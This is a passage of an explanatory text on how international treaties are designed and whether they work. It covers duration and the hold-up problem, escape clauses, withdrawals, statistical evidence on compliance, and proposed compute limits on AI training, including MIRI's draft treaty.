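Negotiators also decide how long an agreement will last and how members can leave it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, the fur seal treaty had an initial term of fifteen years, and Kyoto's first emission limits covered only five. A shorter agreement lets countries correct mistakes sooner, but the prospect of new talks can change how they behave long before the talks begin.

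### Why short agreements discourage investment

Suppose two countries will have to cut their emissions next year. One of them can spend 6 now on wind farms that would make its cuts 10 cheaper. If they have already fixed their limits, the first country keeps the whole saving and gains 4. If they negotiate after the wind farms are built, the other country will ask the first for larger cuts, because it can now make them cheaply. If they split the gains equally, the first country keeps only 5 of the 10. It would lose 1 by building the wind farms, so it doesn't build them.

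Economists call this the hold-up problem. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions in climate talks said countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

When countries are about to renegotiate their limits, the owner of a long-lived investment keeps less of its future value the more countries there are. Suppose a turbine costs 100, a tenth of it wears out each year, and its owner has a discount factor of 0.9. What is left next year saves the owner 90 in new purchases, which is worth 81 today. If next year's limits are already fixed, the owner keeps all 81. If ten countries are about to renegotiate them, they share the saving and the owner keeps about 8.

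In Harstad's model, a series of short agreements can leave every country worse off than no agreement. Countries invest less in clean technology before the talks, partly because they expect the agreement to ease the climate problem anyway. This outcome is most likely when there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting. The countries would then do better to rule out talks, but once they have invested, all of them gain by negotiating.

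Emissions limits that cover many years avoid most of the problem, because countries have time to benefit from what they build. The problem returns in the final years, when the next talks are close. Harstad proposes making the last limits stricter than otherwise necessary, because a country that is allowed to emit very little has to find clean energy. For the same reason, a short agreement needs deeper cuts than a long one.

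### How long an agreement should last

The case against very long terms is that nobody knows what the right limits will be in several decades. Clean technology may become much cheaper, or climate change may do more damage than scientists expected.

In a simple example, each round of talks costs countries 12 in lost investment. The new limits suit the first year perfectly, but as circumstances change, they cost 1 in the second year, 2 in the third, and so on. The last column doubles these later costs.

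| Length of agreement | Average cost per year | Average cost if circumstances change twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 years | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 years | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 10 years | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| 20 years | 10.1 | 19.6 |

Five years is the best length in the first case, and three or four in the second.

Harstad finds that an end date is worthwhile only if unpredictable changes are large enough. If clean technology costs twice as much, the changes must be twice as large to justify one. A permanent agreement can be best because greenhouse gases gradually leave the atmosphere, so the effects of past surprises fade. If the gases stayed forever, any uncertainty would justify an end date. Countries could also keep a permanent agreement if they could write a formula that adjusted its limits to events.

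It is better to keep old limits in force until the parties agree on new ones than to let them expire. New START left no binding limits when it expired. If the limits that stay in force are strict, a country with plenty of clean energy can live with them, which strengthens its position in the talks and gives it a reason to invest in clean energy beforehand. Countries would then repeatedly promise deep cuts and later relax them. In Harstad's model, this can produce the best outcome, even though it looks like weakness.

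In practice, an agreement's length also depends partly on scheduling. The Kyoto Protocol's second commitment period lasted eight years so that it would end when countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement were due to begin. Countries update their Paris pledges every five years.

### Using a short agreement as a threat

The hold-up problem can also encourage countries to join. In the basic participation model, at most three do. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) lets members choose how long the agreement lasts as well as how much to cut emissions.

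If twenty countries are expected to join and one stays out, the other nineteen can sign a long agreement without it, or sign a short one and wait for it to join later. With a short agreement, the hold-up problem discourages them from investing in clean energy in the meantime. The absent country also loses, because it would have benefited from their lower emissions, so it may prefer to join at the start. If it does, all twenty sign a long agreement, and the threatened short one is never signed.

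Earlier threats to abandon a treaty were hard to believe because carrying them out would have hurt the members. Here the remaining members may prefer a short agreement because it avoids locking in a smaller group. The table applies Harstad's formulas for this model, with a discount factor of 0.9. The first column compares how steeply the costs of clean energy and of using less energy rise.

| Cost of clean energy relative to using less energy | Largest stable group |
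|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 9 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 30 |

When clean energy is expensive, countries would build little of it anyway, so a pause in investment is a weak threat. When clean energy is very cheap, a large group would lose so much from a pause that it would rather sign a long agreement without the missing member.

These large groups are only possible outcomes, because smaller groups are stable too. The result also depends on the order of events. Harstad mentions later work by Eichner and Kollenbach, who changed the timing to remove the hold-up problem and found that the group was small again. The threat also works only if countries expect the absentee to return at the next round. When the United States stayed out of Kyoto, the members did not respond this way but kept the five-year period that negotiators had already written into the protocol.

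### Breaking a rule without ending the agreement

A government may want an agreement to survive but find it too hard to comply during a crisis. An escape clause lets it temporarily suspend an obligation without violating the agreement, if it gives something up in return. Rosendorff and Milner explain in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) why nearly all trade agreements have such a clause.

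In the repeated game with T = 5 and C = 3, a state gains 2 by cheating. Suppose each of two states faces intense pressure at home in one year out of ten, never both in the same year, and that cheating in such a year gains it 20. With δ = 0.9, a state loses 18 if cooperation ends, so it complies in ordinary years and cheats in its first year of pressure. One of the two states will face such a year every five years on average, so the agreement won't last long.

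An escape clause changes this if the penalty for using it is about right.

| Penalty for using the clause | In an ordinary year | In a year of intense pressure | What happens to the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The state uses the clause | The state uses the clause | It survives but restrains nobody |
| 10 | The state complies | The state pays and later returns | It survives and usually works |
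| 25 | The state complies | The state cheats | It collapses at the first crisis |

The penalty must be higher than the ordinary gain from breaking the rule, or governments will use the clause all the time. It must also be low enough that a government in trouble would rather pay it than lose the agreement. In this example, any penalty between 2 and about 17 meets both conditions. No outside enforcer has to collect the penalty, because a state that refuses to pay loses the agreement. An international institution only needs to check that the state has paid and tell the others.

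Rosendorff and Milner also expect escape clauses to make agreements easier to reach. Fearon argued that states bargain harder when they expect the terms to bind them for a long time. If states can later suspend a painful obligation, the initial terms matter less.

World trade rules offer some evidence of how penalties affect the use of escape clauses. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate exporters or face retaliation. Countries used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the less burdensome rules against "dumping", meaning sales at unfairly low prices, more than two thousand times after 1970. Negotiators later eased the penalties for using the main clause by banning retaliation for the first three years of each use. The two rules also deal with different complaints, so the comparison isn't a clean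 test.

The main arms-control treaties let parties withdraw but not suspend the limits temporarily. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that this is because arms control exposes leaders to fewer sudden pressures at home. A simpler explanation may be that temporary cheating on an arms treaty can have permanent effects. A country can remove a tariff after a bad year much more easily than it can persuade a rival to disregard a new missile.

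### The legal ways out

Most treaties contain terms for leaving. In *Terminating Treaties*, Helfer compares negotiating these terms to discussing divorce before a wedding. Helfer also counts thirteen articles of the Vienna Convention that supply rules where a treaty has none. Articles 54 and 56 contain the basic rules on withdrawal described earlier.

Under Article 62, a state can rely on a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. A government that simply finds compliance more expensive than it expected would struggle to meet this test.

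Many arms-control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party has to give its reasons, but it judges for itself whether they are good enough.

| Treaty | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events, explained to the UN Security Council |
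| START I | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Ottawa landmine convention | 6 months | Reasons required; no exit during an armed conflict |
| Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement | 1 year | No notice in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | Extraordinary events; no exit during an armed conflict |

Giving notice of withdrawal removes the advantage of surprise. A state that cheats in the weapons game gets T = 5 while the other side still keeps its promise. If it gives notice instead, the other side can prepare, and both then get N = 1. A state that wants the advantage of surprise will therefore cheat without withdrawing, and lawful withdrawal will attract only a state that has come to prefer N to C, perhaps because a third country now threatens it.

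Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, connect exit terms to the problem an agreement has to solve, such as enforcement. Finke reports that a notice period of four months would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements they analysed, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three months is short. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), exit terms may encourage states to join because they insure a state against changes it cannot foresee, and because a long notice period protects it from sudden departures by others.

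### Which states leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, in data covering 534 organisations and 198 countries. The states that left had often come to want different policies from the other members, and many were losing power. A declining state has reason to threaten to leave while the other members still need it, whereas a rising state can wait until it is stronger.

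The evidence mostly fits the view that governments use withdrawal as a bargaining move. Governments carried out about 10% of their threats to leave, and about half of those that left came back. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. The country won lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended.

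In 2019 the same two researchers studied about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. They found that the main factors were diverging preferences and contagion, where one departure leads to others, followed by levels of democracy. Nationalism was not a key driver. In their later, larger study, they reached the same conclusions about preferences and nationalism but no longer found that contagion is normal. Departures sometimes cluster, mainly during geopolitical turmoil or when one country leaves several organisations at once. Other researchers still regard nationalism as an important cause.

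Most organisations survive a departure. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt a general link between withdrawal and an organisation's death, although they later found a higher risk when founding members leave. These results may not apply to every treaty, because the data include only formal organisations with at least three members and a secretariat. This excludes the Paris Agreement and treaties between two rivals.

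### Four treaties that lost members

| Country and treaty | Notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | January 2003 | Disputed |
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | December 2011 | December 2012 |
| United States, Paris Agreement (first time) | November 2019 | November 2020 |
| United States, Paris Agreement (second time) | January 2025 | January 2026 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, Ottawa convention | June 2025 | December 2025 |
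| Finland, Ottawa convention | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Poland, Ottawa convention | August 2025 | February 2026 |

North Korea first gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after international inspectors asked to visit two suspicious sites. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. In late 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea then left with one day's notice, counting the days that had already passed in 1993 towards the three months. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

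Kim Jong Il had led North Korea since 1994, so a change of government does not explain its decision to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The benefits of staying had shrunk, and President George W. Bush had named the country as part of an "axis of evil" in 2002. But if North Korea was already working on a bomb, withdrawing may only have made an earlier decision public. It tested a bomb in 2006. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. No other member has left. South Korea and Japan could probably build nuclear weapons, but they have stayed in the treaty and rely on American protection.

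Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol after both its government and the cost of compliance had changed. A Liberal government ratified the protocol in 2002 and accepted a target of 6% below 1990 emissions. By 2009 emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level, partly because oil production had grown, and a Conservative government was in office. Its environment minister said that compliance would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Under Kyoto's rules, a country lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne by which it missed its target. Canada never faced this penalty because its withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the first period ended. No other country withdrew, but Japan and Russia remained members without accepting targets for the second period.

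The two American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement are harder to attribute to cost, because the agreement's pledges are not binding. Each followed an election won by Donald Trump. Joe Biden's government rejoined in February 2021, but the United States has been outside the agreement again since January 2026. That month it also announced plans to leave the 1992 UN climate convention, which would make another return harder because only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement.

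Finke finds that no country other than the United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement. Staying in requires little, however, and by September 2025 only 57 of 194 parties had submitted the new pledges due that February. Some governments may have lost interest when the United States left, but many had missed earlier deadlines too.

The 1997 Ottawa convention bans anti-personnel landmines. Russia never joined, so its neighbours gave up a weapon that their most likely enemy kept. That mattered less while they thought an invasion unlikely. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the five countries concluded that mines could help to defend their borders. Their assessment of the threat had changed far more than the burden of complying, and Finland had already borne most of that burden by the time it finished destroying about a million mines in 2015.

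The five left within months of one another, but they were responding to the same danger, so the timing alone does not show that one withdrawal led to another. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided in 2025 to stay, and most of the convention's more than 160 members have also remained. Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw during the war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. Several other members objected because the convention has no clause that allows suspension.

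## Do treaties change what states do? The statistical record

The fishing example showed that states can comply perfectly with a treaty that has no effect on what they do. To measure a real treaty's effect, researchers therefore have to estimate what states would have done without it.

### What high compliance proves

In the early 1990s the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly keep their treaties, and that the threat of punishment has little to do with it. They thought states usually fail to comply because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to carry it out, or economic and social conditions have changed beyond its control. As remedies, they preferred better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They distrusted sanctions, partly because only major powers can impose them alone.

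Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this the managerial school. They accept that compliance is high but dispute the reason. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She finds that its orchestras make no more mistakes in concerts than those in a neighbouring district and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what they attempt, and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect the parties to break.

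In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each side threatens to stop cooperating for two periods after a violation. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions about trade, but the earlier repeated games had the same link between depth and punishment.

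Both schools predict high compliance with shallow treaties, so only evidence from deep ones can help show which school is right. The managerial school would expect many cases in which states changed their behavior sharply and kept to the change with little threat of enforcement, while Downs and colleagues would expect such cases to be rare and deeper agreements to have stronger enforcement. Knowing whether violations are deliberate would also help.

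The history of arms control partly supports Downs and colleagues. The first SALT agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing number. SALT II, which never entered into force, would have reduced launchers but let each side's total number of weapons grow by 50 to 70%. The INF Treaty and START I required much deeper cuts, and neither prescribed penalties. Downs and colleagues discount these later treaties because the Soviet system that would have built the missiles was disappearing. That argument is more convincing for START I than for INF, which the two sides signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

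Their best example is trade. Under the GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When members agreed to deeper commitments in the 1990s and created the World Trade Organization, they also made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues think the deeper commitments would have been impossible without stronger enforcement. But governments that had become keener on open trade might have wanted both, so the timing alone doesn't prove that one depended on the other.

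They also find deliberate cheating on the Washington Naval Treaty. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than announced, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. This qualifies the earlier judgement that the treaty hardly needed inspections, since a newspaper could report an extra battleship but not a cruiser's true weight. Two American aircraft carriers also weighed about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. The United States claimed that a clause allowing 3,000 tons of extra protection covered the difference. This case looks more like the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes had in mind.

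The dispute is hard to settle because the two schools can classify the same treaty differently. The INF Treaty had no formal penalties, but each side knew that the other could rebuild its missiles. Downs and colleagues count such informal retaliation as enforcement. By that definition, almost every treaty between military rivals has enforcement.

### States that would have complied anyway

Countries that join a treaty usually differed from those that don't before anyone signed, so comparing the two groups can mislead about the treaty's effect. Suppose 50 countries favour open trade and restrict foreign payments in 20% of years, while 50 others distrust it and restrict them in 80%. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second join a treaty against restrictions, and no country changes its behaviour, members will have restrictions in 32% of years and non-members in 68%. The treaty will appear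 to reduce restrictions by 36 percentage points, but the whole difference comes from selection, meaning how states sort themselves into members and non-members.

A researcher who knows which countries favour open trade can compare members and non-members with similar views, and will find no effect from joining. But governments' intentions are hard to observe, and they affect both whether a state joins and what it does afterwards.

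Political scientists have argued about whether treaties change what states do by studying a commitment to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Under Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement, a member can commit itself to leaving payments for imports and other current international transactions unrestricted, and it cannot formally withdraw that commitment. In records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. In 2000, Beth Simmons controlled for economic conditions and other measurable differences and found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

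Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that much of the change came before countries signed. In roughly the four years before signing, the share of countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. Countries about to sign behaved much like those that had already signed. This is partly because the IMF first encouraged members to remove restrictions and generally urged them to sign only afterwards.

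Von Stein's statistical model estimates who signs and who restricts payments together, and allows unmeasured influences on the two decisions to be related. Among signatories, they are strongly related. With this correction, signing reduces the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifts them and by almost nothing later. Von Stein concludes that the commitment mainly screens out governments that don't intend to comply, because becoming a signatory takes enough effort to deter them. Markets can therefore infer from a signature that a government is serious, but signing does little to bind it.

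Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that means to comply may still be tempted to break the treaty in a later crisis, and its promise may then restrain it. They also argue that a government may remove restrictions early because it is preparing to sign, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for the earlier change. Von Stein had anticipated this argument, reasoning that if governments were building a reputation in advance, their behaviour should not have worsened after they signed, as it did.

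Von Stein's model differed from the original in several ways, including how it allowed for the time since a country's last restriction. When Simmons and Hopkins kept everything else in her model the same, allowing for unmeasured selection reduced the estimate only from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year after a restriction and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second. They also found that one variable in her model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes this kind of estimate unreliable.

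They instead tried to match each new signatory with a non-signatory that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and was similar in other measurable ways. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories they examined.

| Comparison | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Signatories and non-signatories, no corrections | 50 |
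| Simmons's original study, measurable differences removed | Up to 27 |
| Von Stein, first year after lifting restrictions | 13 |
| Von Stein, later years | Almost 0 |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries, year after signing | 24 |

The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 43 points. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences. Simmons and Hopkins used GATT membership and openness to foreign capital as signs of a government's commitment to free markets, but two governments with the same record may still have different plans. In one of their matched samples, about two thirds of the future signatories still had restrictions a year before signing. The IMF generally didn't allow a member to sign with restrictions in place, so some of the later fall may come from that entry requirement rather than from the promise itself.

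There is fairly good evidence that treaties have some effect on what states do, but the size of the effect is poorly established. Even in the smallest estimate that Simmons and Hopkins accept, one year after a country's last restriction, the treaty lowers its chance of restricting again from 24% to 11%. That difference would matter to a bank deciding whether to lend. Screening can also be useful, at least in a stag hunt, because a treaty that only willing states will join gives each member some reassurance about the others.

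### Pooling the studies

A single promise to the IMF may be a poor guide to treaties on weapons or pollution. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, combined 199 estimates from 82 of these studies and covered 53 treaties. Only about that many studies had reported their results in enough detail to combine, according to an interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

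The review covered treaties on trade and finance, security, human rights, the environment, maritime matters and humanitarian crises. Only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, and the GATT was even associated with less child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty in the review, including more child labour and worse human rights practices. The brief suggests that repressive governments may join human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

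Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were more effective. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This favours Downs and colleagues over the managerial school, which had expected much from transparency. It also fits the models in which inspection deters cheating only if somebody responds to the cheating it finds.

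However, the finding on transparency provides little evidence about weapons inspections. The review excluded treaties between only two countries, including SALT, START, New START and the INF Treaty. Having to report to a human rights committee is also very different from letting a rival's officers count missiles.

Hoffman reports in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders) that studies measuring change from a treaty's signature found much larger effects than those measuring it from ratification, and those measuring it from entry into force found none. The researchers infer that negotiating and signing influence governments more than the later legal obligation does. But selection could produce the same pattern. If governments sign when they are already changing course, as many did before accepting Article VIII, the change will cluster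 around the signature whether or not the treaty caused it.

### What an average can hide

This meta-analysis combined results on tariffs, torture and pollution, whereas a meta-analysis of medical trials usually combines similar treatments and similar outcomes. To compare the results, the researchers converted them into Z-statistics, which normally divide an estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 points, and another finds a cut of 20%, with a standard error of 10 points. The first has a Z of 4 and the second a Z of 2, although the second treaty may have achieved far more. Z-statistics are therefore better at showing whether there was an effect than how large it was.

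The 53 treaties were also only those that researchers had chosen to study, out of more than 250,000. Trade figures are easier to find than records of secret weapons work. A treaty whose effects nobody has measured well can look the same in the results as one that failed. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough, and call for better evidence.

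Sorting treaties into these categories also takes judgement. The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed public criticism as a form of enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties, while the later brief gives sanctions and expulsion as examples. The American survey experiments described earlier suggest that criticism alone can change opinion, so it matters whether treaties that rely only on criticism are counted as having enforcement.

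Pooling studies also does not remove the selection effects in them. Hoffman and colleagues judged only two of the 82 studies to have a serious risk of bias. That seems generous given the dispute over Article VIII, in which careful researchers with the same data disagreed about whether the commitment had any lasting effect, and few treaties have records as complete as the IMF's.

### Kyoto and carbon leakage

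Estimates of the Kyoto Protocol's effect differ in much the same way. Many former communist countries emitted less than in 1990 mainly because their industries had collapsed before the protocol existed, so comparing their emissions with 1990 overstates the treaty's effect.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, estimated that binding targets reduced emissions within the countries that accepted them by about 7%. To deal with selection, they used membership of the International Criminal Court as an instrument, because it predicts whether a country takes on a target but should not otherwise affect its emissions. That assumption is open to doubt, since governments that favor international courts may also adopt more green policies for other reasons.

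Almer and Winkler (2017) compared each country that had a target with a weighted mix of countries that had none, chosen so that the mix's emissions had followed the same path as the country's before the treaty. They found very little evidence that the targets had reduced emissions in the major emitters they studied.

Even the 7% cut may not have helped the climate. If a country closes a steel plant that emits 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year and imports the steel from one that emits 12 million, its own emissions fall but the world's rise, which economists call carbon leakage. When Aichele and Felbermayr counted the emissions from making the goods that each country consumed, they found no reduction. If so, governments could have complied with the treaty, and even cut emissions at home, without reducing global emissions.

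### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never tried to build a bomb, but most probably would not have tried without the treaty either. Suppose 5 of 100 members (5%) start weapons programmes, compared with 5 of 20 outsiders (25%). If three of those five outsiders stayed out because they had already decided to build a bomb, their programmes are not evidence of what membership does. Excluding them lowers the outsiders' rate to 2 in 17, or about 12%, and narrows the gap from 20 percentage points to about 7.

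In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to remove selection bias by accounting for states' underlying willingness to make such commitments, and still found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is probably the best statistical evidence that an arms-control treaty has changed behaviour, but it comes from a small number of weapons programmes, so a few doubtful cases can greatly affect the result. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, while Iraq, Libya and North Korea worked on weapons as members. American protection and pressure also discouraged several countries from seeking weapons, and it is hard to separate their effect statistically from that of the treaty they supported.

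### Which treaties get which clauses

States choose a treaty's provisions as well as its members, which creates a second selection problem. To find out what treaties normally contain, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' published collection. A random sample avoids the usual bias towards famous treaties. About half the agreements had provisions for settling disputes, which were more common where states faced uncertainty or had stronger incentives to cheat.

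Treaties with strong enforcement provisions often deal with harder problems. Comparing them with other treaties could therefore understate the value of enforcement, just as a strong drug can look harmful because hospitals give it to the sickest patients. The comparison could also overstate that value, because governments may accept penalties only when they already expect to comply. The better results of treaties with enforcement provisions are encouraging, but they do not show that adding penalties to an existing treaty would improve it.

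How long a treaty lasts is also a poor measure of how committed its parties are. Julian Nyarko argued that formal US treaties signal more commitment than executive agreements, which presidents conclude without the Senate's approval, because the treaties last longer. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, disputes using durability to measure commitment. Negotiators may choose a short term because they expect circumstances to change, and still mean to keep every promise while the agreement lasts.

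### Conditions with statistical support

Reciprocity has the most direct support from behaviour outside the laboratory, which comes from the laws-of-war data. The pooled review gives weaker support for enforcement provisions. The withdrawal data link departures to diverging preferences, but do not show that any particular exit clause makes an agreement last.

Experiments support the claims about entry thresholds, unequal costs and public criticism, but they were mostly run with students or survey participants whose choices had small consequences. The claims about trade penalties and payments between governments rest on models and a few well-documented treaties, such as the fur seal convention and the Montreal Protocol. The claim that inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating but not enough to help an attacker rests on a model and archival records.

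More data will help with some of these questions, particularly in trade and the environment, where many countries join agreements at different times and publish yearly figures. It will help much less with arms control between great powers, because there have been only a handful of such treaties and often the same two governments signed them.

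## Proposed limits on high-compute AI training

No state has signed a treaty limiting the compute used to train an AI model, so researchers cannot study how states behave under one. They can instead judge proposals by the conditions that helped or hurt earlier agreements. Participation may be the hardest condition to meet, because a single country that keeps training bigger models could undo what the others gain by stopping.

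### Where to draw the line

Before training a model, developers cannot reliably predict what it will be able to do, but they can calculate how many operations the training will take. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the chips used for training come from only a few suppliers. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that most proposals since 2023 therefore regulate training above a compute threshold.

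The proposals they reviewed include those of Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. The table lists these alongside two laws and compares each threshold with the compute used to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that this training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any model then known. The largest training runs of 2026 are probably bigger, but companies rarely publish the figures.

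| Proposal or law | Threshold (FLOP) | Rule above the threshold | Grok 4's compute as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Regulation; only a joint international body could exceed 10²⁴ | 500,000 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint laboratory could train; nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5,000 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | International standards | 500 |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Training only after safety evaluations | 50 |
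| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for developers | 50 |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | 5 |

The four proposed treaty thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. This range contains five powers of ten, so although powers of ten are easy to remember, none is an obvious focal point. A ban on all training would be clearer, but it would also stop work on spam filters and medical imaging.

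The threshold would also have to change, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Miotti and Wasil want member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and other researchers suggest a review every couple of months. Each review would give a dissatisfied member a new chance to hold out for better terms.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow training above the threshold under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable. This is less restrictive than a ban, so more governments might join. The agreement's depth would depend on whether an institute would pause work at its own country's leading company.

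### A draft treaty in fifteen articles

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has proposed a much stricter design. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with a commentary on each article. They describe the numbers in the treaty as best guesses.

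The draft sorts training runs by size. The last column shows how long each run would take on sixteen H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Rule | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No permission needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site | A week to two years |
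| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit. People could keep using them, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. The agreement is very deep, in that it would require companies to act very differently from how they otherwise would.

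Each country would have 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into a declared site and would have to accept continuous monitoring there. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Governments would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Whether inspectors could find hidden chips is a separate problem that affects compliance.

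Limits on compute alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could do in a week. To keep up, the treaty would have to reduce the largest unmonitored cluster from sixteen H100s to less than one within three years, and inspectors would soon have to check home computers.

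The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. They acknowledge that a handful of researchers pursuing a different approach on ordinary hardware would be much harder to detect.

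### Two countries in charge

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the agreement. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could also amend the treaty, while other countries could only recommend changes. The two powers would fund the regular budget, at least until the council admitted more members.

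The proposed agreement follows the distribution of power, much as the Washington Naval Treaty did. It has no minimum participation clause, but its council cannot work without both the United States and China, which has a similar effect. Other governments may find the terms hard to accept. A French or Indian laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to the technical body, and an American or Chinese inspector could refuse permission.

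A country that suspects another of hiding chips can request a challenge inspection, a visit to the suspected site within 24 hours. But the council has to approve the visit by consensus, so the United States and China, as members, could each block an inspection on their own territory, just as they can block enforcement in the UN Security Council. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments all the technical body's information and leaving each to check on the other with its own intelligence services.

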